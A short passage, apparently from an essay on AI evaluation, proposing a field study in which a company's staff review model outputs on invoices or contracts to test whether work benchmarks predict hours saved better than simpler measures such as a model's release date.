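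Twenty models would therefore need about 7,000 jobs. That is too many for a research group to pay experts to review, but a large company may process that many invoices or contracts in a month, and its staff already check them. Software that switches between several developers' models could assign the jobs at random and record what the staff changed. The company would need to agree to publish the results, including those for models it had recommended to its customers.

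The study should also check whether a work benchmark predicts the hours saved better than a simpler measure, such as a general index or the model's release date. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the release date might predict them just as well. If it does, the benchmark gives a firm choosing a model no extra information, however realistic its tasks are. A result from accounting would not apply to nursing or stage design, so each field would need its own study, repeated as new models replace the ones tested.
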